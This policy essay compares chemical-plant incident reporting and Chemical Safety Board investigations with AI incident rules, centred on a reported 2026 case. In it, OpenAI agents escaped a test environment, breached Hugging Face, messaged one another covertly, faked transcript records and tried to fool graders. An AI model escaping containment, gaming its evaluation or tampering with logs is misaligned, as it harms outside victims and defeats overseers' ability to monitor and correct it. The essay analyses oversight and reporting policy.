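Suppose pressure rises in the chlorine reactor and the automatic valve sticks, but an operator closes another valve by hand with a minute to spare. Nobody is hurt and no gas escapes, so the company has nothing to report to the Board, and the event will not appear in the accident history it files with EPA. The company must still start an investigation within 48 hours, as it would if the reactor had burst.

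Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and expose many of the same weaknesses. Keeping the reports inside the company probably makes staff more candid, since they can admit mistakes without telling a regulator. If something worse happens later, investigators can still use the reports to find out what the company knew.

One weakness is that the company decides which events qualify. Whether an event "could reasonably have resulted" in a catastrophe is open to argument, and if managers decide it was trivial, nobody outside the company will hear of it. Another weakness is that other plants can't learn from a near miss unless the company chooses to share it.

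### When AI developers must report

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline is narrower than it seems because it covers only critical safety incidents, and most kinds of critical safety incident require someone to have been harmed.

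New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would allow seven days. The EU's Code of Practice has a scale that depends on what happened:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

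The Code presumably treats a hacked computer as more urgent than a death because an attack may still be spreading, and an early warning can help other companies defend themselves. The Code also requires updates until the company has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The reports must include a root-cause analysis, which goes further than OSHA's standard.

The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. This resembles OSHA's advice about facts and blame, but it may not reassure a company's lawyers.

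All the AI deadlines are longer than the Board's eight hours, but what triggers a report matters more. The chemical rule also requires a report only after harm, but one worker in hospital or $1 million of damage is enough. SB 53 requires a report after any bodily injury if a model escaped control or someone stole it. For most other disasters, the threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is a thousand times the chemical rule's figure for property damage.

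In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (April 2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues looked at what such triggers miss. They set out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign and an alleged plot to use ricin. Five incidents warranted escalation, two a lesser alert and three neither. They then varied the facts to see what would change the result.

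Gomez and colleagues concluded that rules requiring reports only after confirmed harm miss serious events, because the developer often sees the dangerous act but not its consequences. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, the developer has the conversation in its logs, but the attack may come months later in another country. The World Health Organization's rules require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people catch it. Similarly, Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation if a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, if someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or if a developer lost control of a model.

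Ten incidents is a small sample, and the researchers chose both the incidents and the criteria. Their own scheme ruled out the ricin case, which they describe as a near miss, so early triggers still miss some cases. But their main point follows from the wording of the laws and does not depend on the sample. They slightly understate it, because they describe SB 53's clause on stolen weights as covering property damage, whereas the enacted text requires death or bodily injury.

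### Eight weeks of warnings

The Hugging Face breach tested these rules three months later. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the incident. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at around this time |
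| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to one of the hacking tests, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, shut it down and begin fixing the flaws they know about |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
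| 19 July | Another alert starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents were looking for the answers to the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold them. They obtained passwords and private code there. Around 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data.

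The events of late May, 27 June and 5 July were near misses as the chemical industry uses the term. OSHA's rule would have required an investigation of each within 48 hours. OpenAI's staff did investigate the second and third that quickly, and in July they made real repairs. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand at the time how significant the agents' actions were. An OSHA-style process would have required the company to write a report listing contributing factors and recommendations, and to review it with everyone affected. This might have brought together the team that noticed something in May and the staff who handled the later alerts.

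An investigation might also have achieved nothing. A hurried team could have blamed a flaw in one piece of software, recommended fixing it and stopped there, which is roughly what happened. The fix on 5 and 6 July dealt with the known flaws, but the agents found another within days. An investigator seeking the root cause would have asked why the agents kept looking for a way out.

Gomez and colleagues suggest a remedy for this too. They point out that EU rules require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause and assess them as one incident. If OpenAI had combined its three warnings, they would have looked like a pattern of agents breaking out of tests, which is much harder to dismiss than one alert on a Saturday.

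### Would a report have come in time?

None of the deadlines applied to the warnings, but if the warnings had been reportable, the length of the deadline would have mattered a great deal. The table shows the last day for reporting for each possible start date.

| Deadline | From the 27 June alert | From the 5 July discovery | From 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 30 June | 8 July | 23 July |
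| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity) | 2 July | 10 July | 25 July |
| 7 days (Moran's bill) | 4 July | 12 July | 27 July |
| 15 days (California) | 12 July | 20 July | 4 August |

The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. Even if California had required OpenAI to report the June alert, the company could have filed on time a day after the attack started. Under a 72-hour deadline, the state would have had the report 11 days before the attack if the deadline ran from the June alert, or three days before if it ran from the July discovery. A report can help prevent an attack only if someone reads it and acts, and three days is not long for a state office to understand a technical problem that OpenAI's leaders had missed. The deadline may do more good by forcing a senior person at the company to sign the report.

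The chemical reporting deadline runs from the release itself, which makes sense for an explosion. In the Hugging Face breach, an eight-hour deadline running from the first command would have expired on the night of 11 July, more than a week before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. A deadline for AI developers therefore has to run from discovery. But a developer that monitors its tests poorly will discover less, so this would reward it for not looking. One solution is to run the deadline from the moment any employee or automated monitor finds evidence of unauthorised access, whether or not managers have agreed on what it means.

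### Applying California's definition

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use an identical definition. They checked the breach against it soon after OpenAI's disclosure.

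The clause on **stolen or altered model weights** applies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI did not report that anyone had taken its models' weights.

The agents did things that OpenAI had tried to prevent, so there is a good case that it lost control of them. But the loss-of-control clause also requires death or bodily injury.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The breach fits the law's description of catastrophic risks well, since they include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. However, the harm must come from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and nothing reported about the breach comes close to that scale.

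The clause on deceiving the developer does not require any harm, but it applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The model must also do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI later said in its technical report that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records of their work so it would not look like cheating. It added that these attempts did not affect the logs its monitors relied on, and that the models were mostly trying to fool automatic graders, with little sign that they meant to fool people. A lawyer for the company could argue that cheating a grader is not subverting the developer's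 monitoring. But the developer built the grader and relied on it, and the clause covers the use of deceptive techniques and does not say they must succeed.

The evaluation condition is easier to judge, because the law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety test therefore overstates the exclusion. The exclusion also applies only to this clause, so a death during a test would still be reportable.

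Arnold and Llerena thought that increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet, since the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries. OpenAI later described the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and as "a critical shift in the security landscape", which makes the condition somewhat easier to meet. It is awkward to say this to the security industry while telling California that the incident did not demonstrate a material increase in risk.

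On the facts now public, a cautious developer would have filed a report, but California's officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke before the outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the agents' behaviour. The definition is also so complicated that officials were always likely to find a reason to decide that the hack fell outside it.

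### Did anyone file a report?

There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a critical safety incident report in California. Because the state keeps these reports confidential, OpenAI could have filed a voluntary one without the public knowing. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reported. SB 53 also lets members of the public file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but the state is required to review only reports from developers. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

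European law is less clear. The Code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches seems to cover the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI has signed the Code. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the AI Act's reporting duty applies to models on the European market, whereas OpenAI says an unreleased research model drove most of the attack. That argument doesn't cover the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells. Those agents also took part and ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI could respond that it had configured them differently from the product, but the Act regulates the model.

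OpenAI did file a report with the European Commission about a different incident. Outside researchers found that its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring and written about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, and a Commission spokesperson later said that the Commission had received a report but did not say when. It is the only report that the Commission has confirmed receiving from OpenAI, and it concerns the milder of the two incidents. Nobody has shown that the wiki incident caused any measurable harm.

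In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' attacks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the replies in early December and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's power to fine AI companies began on 2 August, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and the companies may also use that timing in their defence.

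### How California could widen the duty

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office has a point, because if developers had to report every time a model cheated, officials would receive thousands of reports and read very few. OpenAI reviewed millions of its models' test and training runs and found that cheating is common.

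Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, the earlier bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 set a 72-hour deadline and applied to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. That definition would have avoided the argument about deception, though lawyers could still have disputed whether the risk had increased. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the summer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

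Arnold and Llerena propose reporting whatever would most change the government's understanding of the risk, such as a model's unexpected ability to hack or a security failure. They accept that most of these reports could wait until the company has dealt with the emergency. In urgent cases, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later, as under the Chemical Safety Board's rule. They also want an agency to be able to adjust what triggers a report, because an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine two years later.

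Rules modelled on the chemical system could divide events into two groups. A developer would notify the state within 72 hours if an agent got into an outside system without permission, or if anyone stole a frontier model, whether or not harm followed. It would investigate lesser escapes within 48 hours and keep the reports. The breach of Hugging Face would clearly have been reportable under this rule, as would the agents' earlier unauthorised use of outside accounts in May. The June alert would have stayed inside OpenAI, but somebody would have had to sign a written report on it.

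California would also have to ask for more detail. Its form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The chemical form is about as brief, but the Chemical Safety Board can follow up with its own investigators. The office that receives California's reports has no comparable team, so it may never learn more than the form tells it.

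### What OpenAI's investigation covered

OpenAI published far more than any law required. Its staff described parts of the incident at the Black Hat security conference in August (Fortune, 2026). Its 38-page technical report includes a timeline accurate to the minute. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check the main findings.

Measured against OSHA's list, the report describes the events and the technical factors well, and it gives a causal explanation that other developers can use. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another while looking for help. The company had also trained the main model to be unusually persistent, and had sometimes rewarded it for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended. A model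 like this, given plenty of time and a task it cannot complete, will tend to look for another way to get the answer.

The recommendations are also fairly specific. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags worrying behaviour. It expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is believable but easy to make in hindsight, because the company tuned the system knowing what it had missed.

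The report says much less about people. It does not explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, or what the team that noticed the problem in May did with the information. A chemical investigator would start with these questions. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier signals could have led to a faster response and says it is reviewing its processes separately.

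Critics noticed the omission. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question, and that the company seemed to have carried on as usual despite warning signs. The outside researchers could not answer that question because they had agreed with OpenAI not to examine it.

A report can explain a bad decision made on a Saturday without naming the person who made it. OpenAI can fairly argue that naming that person would discourage the next one from speaking up, and OSHA's guidance on blame supports that. The report could instead say what the staff on call could see, what rule they were following, whether they had the authority to stop the test and what would have been lost by stopping it. If they followed the rule correctly, the rule is the root cause.

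### What Anthropic disclosed

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Meta also disclosed an incident. SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents, according to Mission Local.

Anthropic deserves credit for coming forward, since no American law obliged it to. But its disclosure left European officials with questions, and in October the Commission asked both companies to give more detail about the breaches and to say whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. A standard reporting form would have collected the victims' locations at the outset, much as the chemical form collects information about evacuations.

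Voluntary disclosure also makes companies hard to compare. A developer that finds and publishes five incidents looks worse than one that never checked its logs. KQED observed in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose. METR has catalogued 44 incidents involving AI agents, but it can't make companies contribute, so the count probably depends as much on which companies are willing to disclose incidents as on whose models misbehave.

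### The records an investigator would need

An investigator at a chemical plant can examine the burst vessel, but after an AI incident most of the evidence is data that the company can delete in the ordinary course of business. Some of it disappears during the clean-up. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. This was sensible security, but wiping a disk destroys evidence unless someone copies it first.

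SB 53 does not require developers to keep their test logs. The EU's Code calls for companies to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. Neither guarantees that the original records will still exist when somebody realises there has been an incident.

To make a proper investigation possible, a developer would have to keep at least:

- **What the agents did.** This means every command and message, with the time, and any reasoning the model wrote down. The store must be one that the agents cannot reach, since OpenAI's models tried to alter records of their own work.
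- **The surrounding systems.** Network and login records show where an agent went, and copies of the affected machines show what it changed there.
- **The model itself.** Investigators need the exact version involved to repeat the test. OpenAI moved its research model into restricted storage, which keeps this possible.
- **How the company set up the test.** The file should contain the tasks, the instructions, the safeguards that staff switched off and the name of whoever approved it.
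- **What people decided.** For each alert, the company should record who saw it, what they concluded, why, and who allowed work to resume.

The last item would take up almost no storage, but it is the record that a company's lawyers will like least. It is also the most obvious omission from the public account of the Hugging Face breach.

Keeping every log forever would be expensive, because a large developer may run millions of tests. The July timeline gives some idea of how long is enough. OpenAI traced the first relevant activity by its agents to 20 April. On 20 July, 91 days later, it connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost its records of the events in May. A 90-day limit would have erased the earliest record one day before OpenAI made the connection.

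A year would be a safer minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk tests, and a company should stop deleting any logs as soon as an alert suggests that an agent has left its test environment. It should then keep the file for at least as long as the model, or anything trained from it, is in use, just as chemical plants keep a hazard analysis for the life of the process. The duty to keep logs has to cover high-risk tests that seem to go well, because on 27 June nobody at OpenAI knew that the alert was part of an accident.

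## Investigating from outside: the Chemical Safety Board and its missing AI counterpart

After a serious chemical accident, investigators from the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can enter the plant, question staff under oath and demand the company's records. The company doesn't decide which questions they ask. No American agency does the same job for AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation, and they first had to agree with OpenAI on the limits of their work.

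### What the Board may do

The Board's powers come from one paragraph of the Clean Air Act, which the CSB reprints. The Board must investigate accidental releases that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, and publish the cause. It can leave some cases to other agencies, but not if the release killed or seriously injured a member of the public. It must also investigate releases that could have caused a number of deaths or injuries among the public, so Congress required an outside investigation of some near misses.

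After showing their credentials and a written notice, investigators can enter the site, inspect equipment and files, and take samples. Workers and their representatives have a right to take part in the inspection. The Board can also hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, and order a company to answer written questions by a set date. If the company refuses, the Board's chair or EPA can enforce the request.

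A dispute with ExxonMobil tested the limits of these powers. In 2015 an explosion at the company's refinery in Torrance, California, threw a large piece of equipment close to a tank of hydrofluoric acid, which can form a deadly cloud. The tank did not leak, but the Board wanted to know what would have happened if it had. ExxonMobil argued that the Board could demand information only about the accident that had occurred, and a district judge refused to enforce some of the subpoenas. A federal appeals court then upheld the Board's authority to ask about potential releases as well, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB’s Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases*.

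The law also protects the Board from other parts of the government. EPA and the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, cannot direct the Board's staff or review its reports before publication, and no court may review a report afterwards. When the Board sends a budget request to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. The President appoints the five members with Senate approval and may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

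Records that the Board obtains are open to the public by default. A company that wants to keep a record confidential must convince the Board that publication would probably substantially harm the company's competitive position. Even then, the Board can't use this rule to withhold the record from Congress.

People suing for damages may not use the Board's findings, conclusions or recommendations as evidence. A dead worker's family can still sue and get the same maintenance records from the company, but they must prove their case without the Board's report. This rule lets the Board explain an accident without deciding who pays for it, and gives managers one less reason to resist the inquiry. But the protection is fairly narrow, because it covers suits for damages and does not mention prosecutions or regulators' fines.

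### Fifteen months at Shell's Monaca plant

The Board's investigators start by interviewing witnesses and collecting documents, according to the CSB. They send equipment and chemical samples to independent laboratories and check the company's actions against its own procedures and industry practice. They may discuss the evidence with managers, workers, unions and other authorities while they draft the report. The Board's members then vote on it.

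One recent case concerned a Shell plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, that turns ethane into ethylene, the raw material for a common plastic. The plant heats the ethane in seven furnaces, and the reaction produces solid carbon, called coke, which collects in a large vertical pipe at each furnace. Shell had not cleaned these pipes since the plant opened in 2022, and in spring 2025 it decided to clean all seven.

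Workers had isolated Furnace 5 from the rest of the plant by closing two valves in a row so that they could clean the pipe there. On 4 June 2025 they were putting the furnace back into service while four others were still producing hot, flammable gas. A process control engineer who had never done the job before opened both valves by mistake. Gas flowed backwards into the furnace, where pilot flames were already burning, and exploded about six minutes later. Nobody was hurt, but 15 employees evacuated and Shell put the damage at $95 million, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026).

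The Board investigated why one engineer's mistake could blow up a furnace, and gHale's *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (2026) describes its findings. The control screen showed three nearly identical valves, with names that differed only in the last digit, and the engineer did not have to confirm the command. Shell had already identified this backflow as a potentially fatal explosion hazard in its process hazard analyses. The company that licensed the furnace design had supplied automatic controls that could prevent it, but Shell had not set them up for this stage of the work.

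Shell had relied on 11 other controls, all of which depended on people knowing and following the company's policies. Because they shared this weakness, an unfamiliar task and a confusing screen were enough to defeat all 11 in one afternoon. If each control had failed one time in ten, independently of the rest, all 11 would have failed together only once in 100 billion attempts.

In *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire*, published on 16 September 2026, the Board recommended that Shell install an engineered control to prevent backflow in every mode of operation. It also asked Shell to search the unit's hazard analysis for other serious hazards controlled only by procedures. The second recommendation could prevent accidents unrelated to these valves.

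The Monaca report suggests what an outside investigator could add at an AI company. OpenAI's staff saw a security alert on 27 June 2026 and advised that the hacking test could continue. An investigator who took the Board's approach would ask whether anything apart from that judgement kept the agents off the internet, and whether someone at OpenAI had already recorded this as a weakness.

### What BP's injury rate concealed

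The Board's best-known investigation followed an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. Workers were restarting a distillation tower and overfilled it, partly because a faulty gauge showed the level falling while it was rising. Liquid fuel poured out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off safely, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in or near temporary trailers beside the unit and injured 180 people.

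BP treated the low rate of personal injuries at Texas City as evidence that the refinery was safe. The Board concluded in its final report in March 2007 that the rate had given a misleading picture of process safety. An injury rate counts a worker who slips on a wet floor but not a tower that overfills without catching fire. The Board found that most start-ups of the tower involved in the accident had reached abnormally high liquid levels or pressures in the previous five years. BP had not investigated them as near misses. Managers could therefore see the injury figures improve while the conditions for an explosion remained.

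The Board also examined BP's management and its regulator, OSHA. It found that BP had cut budgets for years despite the refinery's poor condition, that operators had worked 12-hour shifts for a month or more without a day off, and that the company had passed up chances to replace the vent stack. It criticised OSHA for rarely doing thorough planned inspections under its own process safety standard. OSHA was investigating the same explosion and fined BP heavily, but an agency is unlikely to list its own lack of inspections among the causes. The Senate committee had predicted much the same in 1989.

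In August 2005, long before finishing its investigation, the Board urged BP to set up an independent panel to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for acceptable process safety, so the problem was not confined to Texas City. BP appointed the panel voluntarily, but at the request of a federal body that was running its own investigation and could compare the results.

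AI developers could make BP's mistake with their own statistics. A company might report that its chatbot gives fewer harmful answers every quarter, but that figure measures frequent, mostly minor failures and is a poor guide to whether an agent could escape from a test environment. An outside investigator would have reason to ask which figures reached senior managers and whether any of those figures tracked rare, severe failures.

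### Slow reports, empty seats and no money requested

The Board's investigations are thorough, but some take years.

| Accident | Final report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| BP Texas City, March 2005 | March 2007 | 24 months |
| Dow, Plaquemine, Louisiana, July 2023 | February 2026 | 31 months |
| Shell Monaca, June 2025 | September 2026 | 15 months |
| U.S. Steel, Clairton, Pennsylvania, August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |

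The Dow case involved explosions and the release of more than 31,000 pounds of toxic ethylene oxide, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on the 2023 Explosion* (2026). A report that takes 31 months can still be useful to a plant that runs for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. The Board can work faster, as it did after the Clairton explosion, which killed two people. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report on August 2025 Fatal Coke* (2026) came out one day before the first anniversary of that explosion.

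The Board also investigates only a small share of serious accidents. Companies reported 495 incidents between 2020, when the reporting rule took effect, and April 2025, roughly 100 a year. The Board has sent teams to about 180 incidents since 1998, around seven a year. It has recently begun to publish short accounts of the others. The first two volumes covered 51 incidents that killed 12 people and caused more than $1.7 billion in damage. These accounts are a poor substitute for full investigations, but they let operators of other plants learn that something went wrong.

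Some of the Board's difficulties have been internal. In 2014 a House committee criticised its chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, over staff departures, delayed investigations and the treatment of employees who disagreed with him. He resigned in 2015 after members of both parties called for him to do so. Katherine Lemos, a later chair, was the only member for much of 2020 and 2021, and left in 2022. A five-member board is supposed to stop one person from running an agency alone, but that only works if the President nominates members and the Senate confirms them.

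In January 2026 the Board had two members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, and fewer than 50 staff, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). The magazine describes the Board as lacking a quorum, but the Board has kept issuing reports because its own rules lower the quorum when fewer than three members are in office. Both members' terms end in February 2027, and the statute has no provision for them to stay until they are replaced. The Board could then have staff but nobody who can vote on a report.

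The CSB's funding is just as uncertain. Its *Budget Request FY 2027* sets out the President's proposal to give the agency nothing. Congress has rejected such proposals before, and gave the Board $14 million for fiscal 2026. An early House bill for fiscal 2027 would have cut this to $8 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The version the committee approved in June restored the full $14 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill for interior, environment, and related agencies on 12 November.

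Neither bill has become law. The Board is operating on a temporary measure that broadly continues last year's funding until 11 December 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress would most likely extend the measure into February or March. The next decision on the Board's funding could therefore come just as its last two members leave.

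The White House argues that the Board duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former senior OSHA official, disagreed in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. Much like the Senate committee in 1989, he pointed to causes that no regulation covers, such as fatigue or a change of management. The Monaca report supports his argument, since an inspector with a list of violations might overlook the layout of a valve screen or the choice between a procedure and an automatic control.

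The cost argument for closing the Board is also weak. Its yearly budget is about a seventh of the damage from the Monaca explosion, so it would cover its cost by preventing one explosion that costly about every seven years. Nobody can count the explosions that its reports have prevented, so this doesn't prove that the Board saves more than it costs.

### Six days at OpenAI

The only published outside investigation of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack was by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, spent a total of six days at its offices and published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is unusually open about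 the terms.

OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It said a model had first gained administrator access to the company's software store on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The researchers were not allowed to check the first claim. Because the period started in late June, it left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May. It also left out the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems.

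The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on investigating such incidents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question is reasonable, but it is the most likely of the seven to produce an answer that reflects well on the model.

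Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The researchers also could not examine whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. Under equivalent limits at Monaca, the Board could have described how the gas reached the flames but could not have asked why Shell had left the automatic controls unused.

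OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed the researchers to publish 30 extracts of the agents' original reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to the company, and they paraphrased others. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The company also commented on the draft more generally, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

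The researchers could not run the model that had done most of the damage, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They needed the credits because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their classifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but an investigator with a free choice would probably have had a different company's model check at least a sample.

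### What the outsiders learned anyway

Despite these limits, the researchers found things that OpenAI's announcements did not mention. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave messages for one another in the shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent sent hundreds of work assignments to others. Some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own task, so that the rest of the group could learn from the result.

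The researchers also changed the account of what the agents were trying to do. Many had impossible tasks, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would count as solutions. They did not use the codes because they believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, a check that OpenAI had never switched on. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal solutions.

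About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The researchers warn that, although the examples they saw were small tests, they could have missed better fakes. OpenAI has said that the agents' tampering did not affect the logs its monitors relied on. Both statements could be true if the monitors used other logs, but a future investigator should not assume that a transcript is accurate just because the company supplied it.

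None of this would have become public without OpenAI's cooperation. After a first visit of two days, the researchers said that their data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much fuller records. Wijk and colleagues think that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind.

They also explain why a reader might want to discount that praise. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the researchers write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and the negotiation of redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and nothing in the report looks like a whitewash. But any investigator who needs the company's permission to come back, however honest,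 would face the same pressure.

| | Chemical Safety Board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the inquiry | A death, serious injury or substantial damage | The company's invitation |
| Who sets the questions | The Board | OpenAI and the researchers together |
| Access to evidence | Entry and subpoena | What OpenAI supplied |
| Testing | Independent laboratories | No access to the main model |
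| Company's control over publication | Must prove likely competitive harm | Could remove non-public information |
| Funding | Congress | No payment; about $400,000 in free credits |
| Time to publish | A year or more | Four weeks |

The invited team does better in the last row. Four weeks after the agreement, other developers could read how the agents had organised themselves and check their own systems for the same behaviour. A Board-style report might have taken until late 2027. The exercise is a good precedent for speed and for sharing raw evidence, but a poor one for independence, because the next company can offer narrower terms or invite nobody.

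Anthropic has since gone further with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. These terms avoid some of the problems with the inquiry at OpenAI, but Anthropic still decides whether the arrangement continues.

### Committees, prosecutors and the European Commission

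Some public bodies can compel evidence from OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues noted that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several state attorneys general were looking into the breach. A congressional committee can subpoena executives and question them in public, but it is less suited to reading a thousand transcripts, and its priorities can change after an election. The FTC and the attorneys general mainly investigate whether a company broke the law. Their inquiries may turn up important facts but can end in a settlement that never explains the accident.

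The European Commission, which could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic by January, is in the strongest position to investigate. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. METR and Redwood had none of these powers. If the Commission used them fully, it could answer questions that the August inquiry could not.

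However, the Commission also enforces the Act and can fine companies. An engineer who tells the Commission about a bad decision on 27 June might be helping to build a case against their employer, and the company's lawyers will prepare every answer with that in mind. The Commission also helped write the rules and the Code of Practice, so it has an interest in finding that the company failed to follow them rather than that they were inadequate. The Senate committee raised both objections to letting EPA and OSHA investigate chemical accidents.

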